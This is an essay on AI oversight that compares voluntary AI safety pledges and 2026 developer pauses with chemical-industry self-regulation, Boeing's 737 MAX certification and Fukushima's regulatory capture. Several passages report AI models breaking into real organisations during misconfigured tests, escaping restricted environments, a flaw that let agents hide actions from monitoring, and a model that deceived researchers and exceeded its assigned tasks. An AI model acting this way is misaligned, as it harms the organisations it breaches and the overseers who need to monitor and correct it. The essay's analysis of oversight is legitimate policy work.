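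Back-checks are possible for AI, but they need some preparation. A factory's boiler is much the same two weeks later, while a developer may have changed its model or safeguards by then. The developer would have to keep the version the auditor tested so that a second team could repeat some of the tests. A public institute could repeat the tests without the staff to audit every developer itself, much as the engineering colleges re-measured only a fifth of the readings in Gujarat.

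Evaluators can also cause harm by mistake. In some cases in 2026, an outside firm incorrectly set up tests of models' hacking ability, and the models reached the systems of real companies. An evaluator that runs such tests has its own duty of safety, and changing who pays it would not prevent such errors. A regulator that licensed evaluators would have to check how they contain the models they test, as well as whether their reports are true.

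## Whether companies restrain themselves when nobody can compel them

In Gujarat, honest audits mainly changed the behaviour of factories that the regulator was likely to punish. AI developers have made most of their safety promises without a regulator to enforce them, so those promises depend largely on whether companies will restrain themselves. The American chemical industry began a long test of such self-restraint in 1989, and economists have measured how its members behaved.

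### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. According to polls, most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so a careful company could do little to restore its reputation on its own. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety and pollution that every member had to accept.

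The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution, and each company chose its own targets. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed an annual assessment of their own company's progress, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for ignoring the codes but had never done so.

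King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the reports on toxic emissions that factories must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their data cover 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Companies with higher emissions than expected were more likely to be members. From 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members.

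The finding about slower improvement is the less certain of the two. It stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies. But that check relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not make members improve faster. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could cite real progress while improving more slowly than its competitors.

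Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of joining the programme from existing differences between companies that join and those that don't. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001, and predicted membership partly from conditions at a company's other plants. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme without directly changing the pollution there. The method assumes that Dow's engineers do not use what they learn in New Jersey to reduce pollution at the Louisiana plant.

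On average, members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable non-member plants. Since the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, membership delayed a plant's progress by about four years.

The same two economists got the opposite result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Their estimate fell to 0.66 accidents when they used a different statistical method, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The results for accidents and pollution may differ because an accident can close a company's own plant and injure its own workers, while gradual pollution mostly harms other people. If that is right, voluntary codes work best where a company already has selfish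 reasons to be careful.

### How weak companies shelter behind a label

When companies share a reputation, each is tempted to let the others pay for it. Suppose 30 companies belong to a programme, and each can spend $10 million on cleaner plants. Each clean-up adds $30 million to the value of the industry's reputation, which all the members share equally. If everyone pays, each company gets $30 million of benefit for its $10 million. But a company that spends nothing while the other 29 pay still gets $29 million.

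A common code makes it easier for companies to get away with carelessness. Without one, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, which would help outsiders tell the careful ones from the rest. King and Lenox describe a common code as a "smoke screen" that makes all members look alike. Membership also gives a company some protection after an accident, because it can say that it followed accepted practice. The companies with the most to hide gain the most from joining, and once they have joined, they have less reason to improve.

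The trade association has a similar temptation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often bears the costs when self-regulation fails. But the chemical industry feared damage to its reputation, which an association can protect by changing public opinion as well as by reducing pollution. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch cannot rely on publicity in this way, because it does not restore fish stocks.

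In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. The scheme started in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits. The auditors certify a company's management system, meaning its procedures for setting goals and checking progress, but do not require any particular level of emissions (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

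Certification seems to have changed little. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no statistically discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. These results do not rule out a small benefit. The programme also had less to add by then, because laws and regulations covered 75% of its original activities in 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

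In Gujarat, auditors measured the pollution itself, and a regulator could act on the readings. The external auditors in the White House accord will instead examine a company's controls, much as the chemical industry's auditors do. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concluded that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, as INPO could with the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

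### Whether AI companies kept their promises

Researchers have scored how well AI companies kept some early promises. In 2023 President Biden's White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased models from theft.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who report weaknesses. A company got a point for an item if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

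Companies scored worst on the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores probably understate what companies did. Most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep security details secret. Some signatories develop few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. But the scores could also overstate the effect of the commitments, since a company gets the same point for something it would have done anyway. The White House created no way to monitor compliance, so outsiders cannot tell a company that protected its models quietly from one that did nothing.

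The most recent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The grades measure safety practices in general, so they are weak evidence of whether companies kept particular promises. More directly relevant is the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified dangers. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI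 risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to treat the grades with care, but it matters less for the finding on pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's published policy.

Anthropic's pledge was the best known. The company had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that promise in a version that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic broke no law and needed nobody's permission. A promise that a company can rewrite still has some value, since the change is public and critics can object, as the institute did when it asked Anthropic to restore the pledge. But the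 promise is weakest when keeping it would hurt the company's business, which is when the people at risk most need it.

Voluntary disclosure has a similar weakness, because an organisation that has not noticed an intrusion cannot repair the damage until the company responsible decides to tell it. OpenAI delayed telling Australia that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It deserves credit for finding these cases by reviewing its own records.

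### The pauses of 2026

Both leading developers also stopped valuable work in 2026 when no law required it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, reported that the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It chose to pause some of its work that summer even though in February it had given up its obligation to pause.

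OpenAI's broadest pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, moved between the company's systems and reached the live internet, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on October 1.

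This is the best evidence that developers can restrain themselves. OpenAI stopped expensive work quickly, looked for its own weaknesses and found serious ones.

But OpenAI also decided when the problem was solved. On October 23, it announced that training had resumed three weeks earlier. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An outside inspector with the power to keep the training stopped could have insisted on checking the fixes first.

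The pauses are also hard to interpret. Each followed a security failure, and by September senators and journalists were watching OpenAI closely. On June 27, when only OpenAI's staff knew about the alarm, they let the test continue. The company may have learned from that mistake, or it may stop more readily when outsiders are likely to find out. These explanations predict different behaviour once public attention moves on, but the pauses so far are consistent with both.

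It is also unclear who inside a company can make a pause last. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override its internal Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the executives. Their evidence ends on June 3, and the companies may have changed these arrangements since. If they have not, the executives who announce a pause can also end it, even if their safety staff disagree.

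### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In late September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

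Nobody outside OpenAI could have blocked the launch, and the company expected the model to be a major improvement, so holding it back was a real sacrifice. However, an agent that exceeds its instructions and misleads its user is also a bad product, and few businesses would trust it with their accounts. Protecting the public was therefore at least partly in OpenAI's commercial interest, as preventing accidents may have been for chemical companies. A harder test of self-restraint would be a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people.

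OpenAI also gave up less than "cancelled" suggests, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and still had a leading model to sell. On November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company claimed that the new version beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. The launch came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. OpenAI itself decided that the new version was safe enough to release, as it had decided to hold back the old one.

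### If we stop, someone worse will take our place

Companies that keep developing a high-risk technology often say a pause would only help a less careful competitor. If Anthropic stopped, for example, its customers and researchers might move to a company with weaker safeguards, which would make the world more dangerous. In this argument, safety is a shared aim, so harm matters equally whichever company's models cause it.

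The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who badly needs a job, can get one in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist without his scruples, who will probably advance the research faster. If only the outcome matters, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning neglected the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do.

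Critics of the AI companies can make the same objection by appealing to an agent-relative duty, which requires each company not to expose strangers to severe danger itself. A haulage company might stop checking its lorries' brakes because it would otherwise lose contracts to a rival whose brakes are even worse. If one of its lorries then kills a pedestrian, the rival's brakes are no excuse, because the pedestrian had not agreed to the risk and the company could have kept its lorries off the road.

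This duty does not require a careful company to leave the business. As long as its brakes are sound, the haulier may compete as hard as it likes, and may even hope to drive the worse company out. So the critics can accept the argument about less careful competitors as a reason to build AI safely, but they reject it as a reason to go ahead without adequate safeguards, the situation Anthropic's old pledge covered.

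Someone who cares only about the shared aim could still support going ahead, but they would need to show that it reduces the total danger. Suppose a careful developer has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a less careful rival has a 5% chance. If the careful developer leaves, the rival takes over its customers and the rival's chance rises to 6%. The total risk is about 8% if the careful developer stays and 6% if it leaves, so leaving is safer even though its customers move to a less careful company.

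The careful developer's own models add 3 percentage points of risk in this example, so its presence reduces total risk only if it lowers the risk from other developers by more than that. It might do so if competitors copied its safeguards or if it persuaded a legislature to require them. It might also raise the risk from competitors by making them hurry. A company that uses the argument should be able to say which of these effects it expects and why, because its employees' belief that they are more careful than competitors doesn't show that its presence reduces total risk.

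The argument is even weaker against a short pause, because a competitor can't take much of a company's business in a few weeks. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days and gave up a release, and by mid-November it was claiming to be ahead of Anthropic again.

### When every competitor can use the argument

Nearly every developer can truthfully say that a less careful company would take its place. Mistral came last of the nine companies in the July index, so if that ranking reflects how careful they are, the other eight could all use this argument, and even the company in last place could point to some future competitor. Mistral would dispute its position, and told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers run and modify their models themselves.

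If all the companies act on the argument, none of them pauses, even if each would rather they all paused than raced. What could get them to pause depends on what each would do if it knew the others had stopped.

A company might be willing to stop as long as its competitors really do. It would then need only reliable information about whether they have stopped, and evaluators working inside each laboratory could supply much of it. But a company might instead prefer to carry on while its competitors stand still, like the chemical company that benefits from the industry's reputation without contributing to it. Information would not be enough in that case, because the company would use it to choose the best moment to break the agreement. Somebody would have to be able to punish the company for breaking it. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit the penalties that an industry association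 can impose on its members, so the companies could not easily punish one another.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that it would make sense to pace the development of AI, which suggests that they would stop if others did. Their conduct since then doesn't settle whether they would, because neither has seen the other pause for long. Bloomberg describes them as locked in a heated battle for business customers.

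Their position on legislation may be more revealing. If a binding rule made every developer pause under the same conditions, a company could no longer argue that pausing would let a less careful competitor get ahead. A company that sincerely relies on this argument therefore has a strong reason to support such a rule, and one that lobbies against it needs another justification for refusing to pause. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with calling for global institutions that could slow development when necessary. It also recommends that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind align their public policy positions with their statements about safety.

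## Whether public bodies have the knowledge and independence to oversee

A rule that made every AI developer pause under the same conditions would need a public body to apply it. The body's staff would have to understand the models well enough to know when a pause was necessary, and be willing to order one when a powerful company or the government objected. Public bodies have lacked both the expertise and the independence they needed in industries they had regulated for decades, including American aviation and Japanese nuclear power.

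### How Boeing certified parts of the 737 MAX

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that the design meets its safety rules. The FAA employs far too few engineers to check every part, so Congress lets it delegate many of the checks to manufacturers. AirInsight explains that Boeing's "authorized representatives" were Boeing employees with permission to act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing kept paying them while they did this work. During the development of the 737 MAX, the FAA handed over more and more of the checks, including those on new flight-control software called MCAS.

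MCAS automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor and could switch on repeatedly. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Delegation works only if the representatives tell the agency what they know. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that Boeing had withheld the results of a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds, and the pilot called the condition "catastrophic". According to Business Jet Traveler, an authorized representative raised concerns within Boeing in 2016 about MCAS, including its repeated activation, but did not pass them on to the FAA.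 Good Morning America reported that the committee also concluded that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety, which helped it avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training.

Boeing's representatives had expertise and access that outside inspectors usually lack, but their careers depended on the company. The FAA therefore learned less about the most important system than about the others.

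The FAA also had problems that delegation does not explain. Its managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer more than 15 fatal crashes over about 45 years if nobody changed MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying, with a warning to pilots, while Boeing worked on a fix, so the decision was less reckless than the estimate alone suggests. But the FAA had the information and the legal power to ground the aircraft, and it did so only after the second crash, when most other countries had already grounded it.

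The committee's Democratic majority staff reached these conclusions (Fortune, 2020). Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, accepted that certification could improve but denied that the system was broken. The wider safety record partly supports him. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person, and the FAA delegated checks throughout that time. The MAX is better evidence against delegating checks on a new and poorly understood system than against delegation in general. Most of what a regulator would need to check in AI is also new and poorly understood.

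### What Congress changed, and what the FAA has handed back

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical function without a command from the crew. The FAA approves each new representative. Before delegating decisions on a critical system, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Company managers who interfere with a representative's work face fines.

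These rules address the MCAS failure quite precisely, but the representatives are still Boeing employees. An expert panel set up under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against them. Managers could still affect a representative's salary or layoff ranking, for example.

The FAA had also taken back from Boeing the separate task of issuing the final certificate that each aircraft needs before delivery. It did this for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume part of the work, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production.

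An accident in January 2024 suggests that a public official's final signature does not make up for too little inspection earlier. A panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the bolts that held it. The FAA was issuing all the MAX airworthiness certificates itself when that aircraft left the factory, so a public official had approved it. Investigators mainly blamed Boeing but also criticised the FAA's oversight. A public agency that signed a permit for each AI model after reading the developer's own test results could make the same mistake.

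### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it is meant to oversee. This can happen without bribery, or even delegation. Before 2011, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) had its own inspectors and legal powers over the companies that ran reactors. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off the power that cooled its reactors, and three of them melted down.

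Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident, the first such commission in its constitutional history (NAIIC, 2012). The ten members included a seismologist, two lawyers and a local resident, and they held 900 hours of hearings (Nuclear Engineering International, *A manmade accident*). They called the relationship between the nuclear regulator, NISA, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, "regulatory capture". They concluded that the accident was "manmade" and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO (summary reproduced in beSpacific, *Report*).

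The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave it no specific instructions. It also let TEPCO put off a review of the plant's resistance to earthquakes. American regulators had told NISA about precautions they required after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but NISA did not pass these on to the operators. The commission thought TEPCO might have prevented the accident by adopting them.

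Two causes of this passivity are particularly relevant to AI. One was a lack of expertise, which the commission thought had led to capture. NISA's officials moved between jobs in its parent ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, and often knew less about the reactors than the people they supervised. The other was that regulators and operators had both assured the public that the plants were safe. Demanding major improvements would have cast doubt on NISA's own assurances and helped people suing to close the plants.

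TEPCO also worked to influence its regulators. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), which reviewed the disaster ten years later, quotes the Diet commission's criticism of the company's "manipulative management culture". But the Diet commission blamed the organisational and regulatory systems rather than the competence of any individual, so appointing better officials to the same agency would probably have achieved little.

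In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a body outside the ministry, and restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear energy. In November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, its first such refusal under the rules adopted after Fukushima. Law can therefore restore a good deal of independence, although Japan made the change only after a disaster had discredited the old agency.

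### The EU's AI Office

The European Union's AI Office has stronger legal powers over AI developers than its British or American counterparts. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers must notify the Office when they expect a model in training to reach the act's threshold for systemic risk. Those that follow the act's code of practice must also send the Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time they release the model.

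Developers do not need approval before a release, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). But the Office can evaluate a model, demand documents and, if it finds a violation, require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also impose fines, which for poor safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

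So far the Office has mostly asked questions. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent its first formal requests in late August. Some concerned security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported in early December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing their replies.

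Any case over the break-ins will probably have to settle whether the act applies to them. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Even if courts accept this, the Office could punish a developer after an escape but would have no authority over the test beforehand.

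The Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, has told the European Parliament that the Office has more than 140 staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that over 40 of them work in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. In the summer of 2026, the two units that enforce the rules employed 71 people between them and expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would still leave them well short of the 160 supervisory staff that the think tank Pour Demain recommends by 2030, a figure cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

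The Office started in 2024 with a budget of about €46.5 million. Gardhouse and colleagues could not establish how it will obtain the computing power it needs to test the most capable models. Commercial cloud services might not be secure enough for some of those tests.

### The British and American testing bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute has less legal power than the AI Office but probably more practical experience. In 2025 it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In its first two years it tested over 30 models and found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to do this for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later, which suggests that developers had learned to make safeguards harder to bypass.

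But the institute cannot make developers fix a weakness it finds or delay a release. It is also part of a government department, so ministers can change its priorities. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards, which let its staff measure what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards. This is good access for a body with no right to demand it, but CAISI's funding is modest. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute.

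President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, shifted control of this work to the National Security Agency, which now uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones qualify for early government access. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance. Neither CAISI nor the security agencies can block a model's release under this scheme.

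The following week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Secrecy may be justified for details that would help hackers, but it also stops outsiders from judging the government's tests. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

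CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he took over, and some officials linked this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). With this turnover, developers have little reason to expect the agency's next request to follow the same policy as its last.

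### Expertise

Money could relieve the shortage of expertise fairly quickly. Gardhouse and colleagues compare base pay for technical roles, mostly senior ones:

| Employer | Base pay per year |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–$422,000, and over $724,000 for some roles |

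The lowest British salary in this range is higher than the highest EU one. The AI Office must also follow the Commission's hiring rules, under which hiring is slow and depends partly on the balance between member states. The office has still attracted some strong researchers, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* acknowledges, and some people will accept lower pay for public work.

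A government could match METR's pay without an enormous budget. At $300,000 each, 100 specialists would cost $30 million a year in salaries, less than a third of INPO's budget in 2010. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that METR employs 30 people to study little more than the risks from AI agents, and infer that the AI Office is stretched, which is fair given its other duties. But METR's size also suggests that a small, well-paid team can learn a great deal.

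Governments can lose expertise faster than they build it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps run the June order's scheme, had nearly 1,000 fewer employees in November 2026 than when Trump took office. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that the agency has since added more than 200 people and expects to hire over 400 more. New employees may take years to gain the experience of those who left.

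### Access

Public bodies cannot buy access to unreleased models if a developer refuses to sell it, so guaranteeing access requires a law. Such a law could let inspectors enter a laboratory, interview staff and read logs, which British and American government testers have no right to do.

The EU has gone further, partly by creating ways for regulators to get information without going through the developers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has set up separate tools for whistleblowers and complaints. An employee who knew about an ignored alarm could tell the Office directly, whereas Boeing's representative had raised his concerns only with his employer.

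EU inspectors have no legal right to enter a laboratory in San Francisco, which limits what European law can achieve. Only American authorities can give public inspectors that right, and the June order did not.

### Political independence

Neither money nor law can fully secure an agency's political independence. Legislatures can help protect it by giving the agency's leaders fixed terms, funding the agency through a levy on the industry, and requiring it to publish its findings. They can also separate the agency from departments that promote the technology, as Japan did. None of the three AI bodies has that separation. The AI Office has units that promote AI as well as units that regulate it, the UK institute belongs to a department responsible for innovation, and CAISI is the AI industry's main contact with the US government.

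Promoting economic interests can weaken oversight even when every official is honest. The European Commission might delay a case against OpenAI because Trump could respond by starting a trade dispute. Bloomberg notes that he has already accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

An agency can also become too dependent on politicians who dislike a company. The June order lets officials help choose which trusted partners receive a model early. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that this could allow "weaponization" against companies at odds with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Defense Department had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. A developer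 that fears such treatment has a reason to focus on pleasing officials rather than on safety.

Concentrating authority in one office increases the danger. In November 2026, Jay Clayton, who already led US intelligence and the government's AI task force, was due to take over the White House cyber office temporarily (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). This may improve coordination, but it leaves fewer senior officials in a position to disagree.

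Regulators' legal protection also depends on politicians respecting it. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The statute lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removal, and Hanson said he was dismissed without cause.

### What this means for licensed auditors

Licensing private auditors would ease the shortage of expertise, and a statute could secure their access. But licensing does much less to protect political independence, because the same state grants and withdraws the licences. A captured agency could keep licensing auditors that were lenient with developers, and a politically controlled one could exclude auditors it disliked. Such exclusion is plausible in the United States. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that administration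 officials distrusted many outside evaluators for their supposed ideology, and that David Sacks dismissed their assessments as "pseudoscience". Trump later endorsed outside audits in the White House accord, but licensed auditors would still depend on officials not changing their minds again. The state could also make it a condition of the licence that auditors not publish, similar to the order CAISI received to stop publishing.

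More than one licensing authority would help. If California, the EU and the US government each licensed auditors and published their reasons, an auditor that one of them excluded could still work under another, and the disagreement would be public. Regulatory markets already allow for several national licensing systems. Developers might still choose the most lenient authority where the law let them, so each government would have to require models released in its market to meet its own standards.

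Goodin would let a legislature reassign oversight if the responsible agency proved incompetent. But if the agency failed because it had been captured, moving inspection to private auditors would not remove the cause of the failure if the agency still controlled the auditors' licences.

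## Who must act when no public body does

The United States has no agency with the legal power to stop a dangerous AI test, and Canada could not stop one in California even if it had such an agency. Several philosophers argue that even if oversight is a duty of states, others have to do something until a state takes it up. They disagree about who has to step in and how much those people or groups have to do.

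### People left without a protector

Goodin points out that if a state's duties are general duties assigned to it, like the lifeguard's, the general duty remains when the arrangement breaks down. He imagines a hospital that admits an acutely ill patient but, through a clerical error, puts her on no doctor's list. She becomes the "residual responsibility" of every doctor on the staff. The same happens when someone's protector proves unwilling or unable to help.

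Goodin applies this to refugees. The duty to give them a home falls on all states together but on no particular one, so each can wait for the others. He therefore thinks one of our more important back-up duties is to organise political action, so that the community does what individuals cannot easily do alone.

Goodin adds in a footnote that states may put their own citizens first only if everyone has a competent protector, so states that want this privilege have a duty to make sure that everyone does. Similarly, bathers who want to swim without a duty to rescue others have to appoint a lifeguard. Goodin does not discuss companies here, but the same reasoning applies to them. A developer that wants to build models and leave the public's protection to the government has a duty to help ensure that a competent public body exists.

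### When obeying the law is not enough

The philosopher Onora O'Neill asks what companies owe when states fail. In *Agents of Justice* (2001), she distinguishes primary agents of justice, who decide how to put principles of justice into practice, from secondary agents, who contribute mainly by following the primary agents' rules. Theories of global justice usually treat states as primary agents and companies as secondary ones. In *Global justice* (2012), O'Neill objects that many theorists assume this with little or no argument.

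The assumption that companies need only obey the law causes trouble when a state is unjust or weak, because there is then very little law to obey. O'Neill points out that companies have several aims and often enough power to make a society more or less just, so they cannot always plead that their only job is to follow the rules and make a profit. She still considers states the best primary agents of justice available.

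The US government can affect what AI developers do, as it did in 2026 when it made Anthropic disable a model. But it has chosen not to regulate developers systematically, and it lacks expertise. Valentini, in *Human Rights, the Political View, and Transnational Corporations*, argues that a state without the capacity to protect people's rights cannot have a duty to do so immediately, but has a long-term responsibility to develop that capacity. A government's ignorance of AI can therefore excuse its inaction only temporarily.

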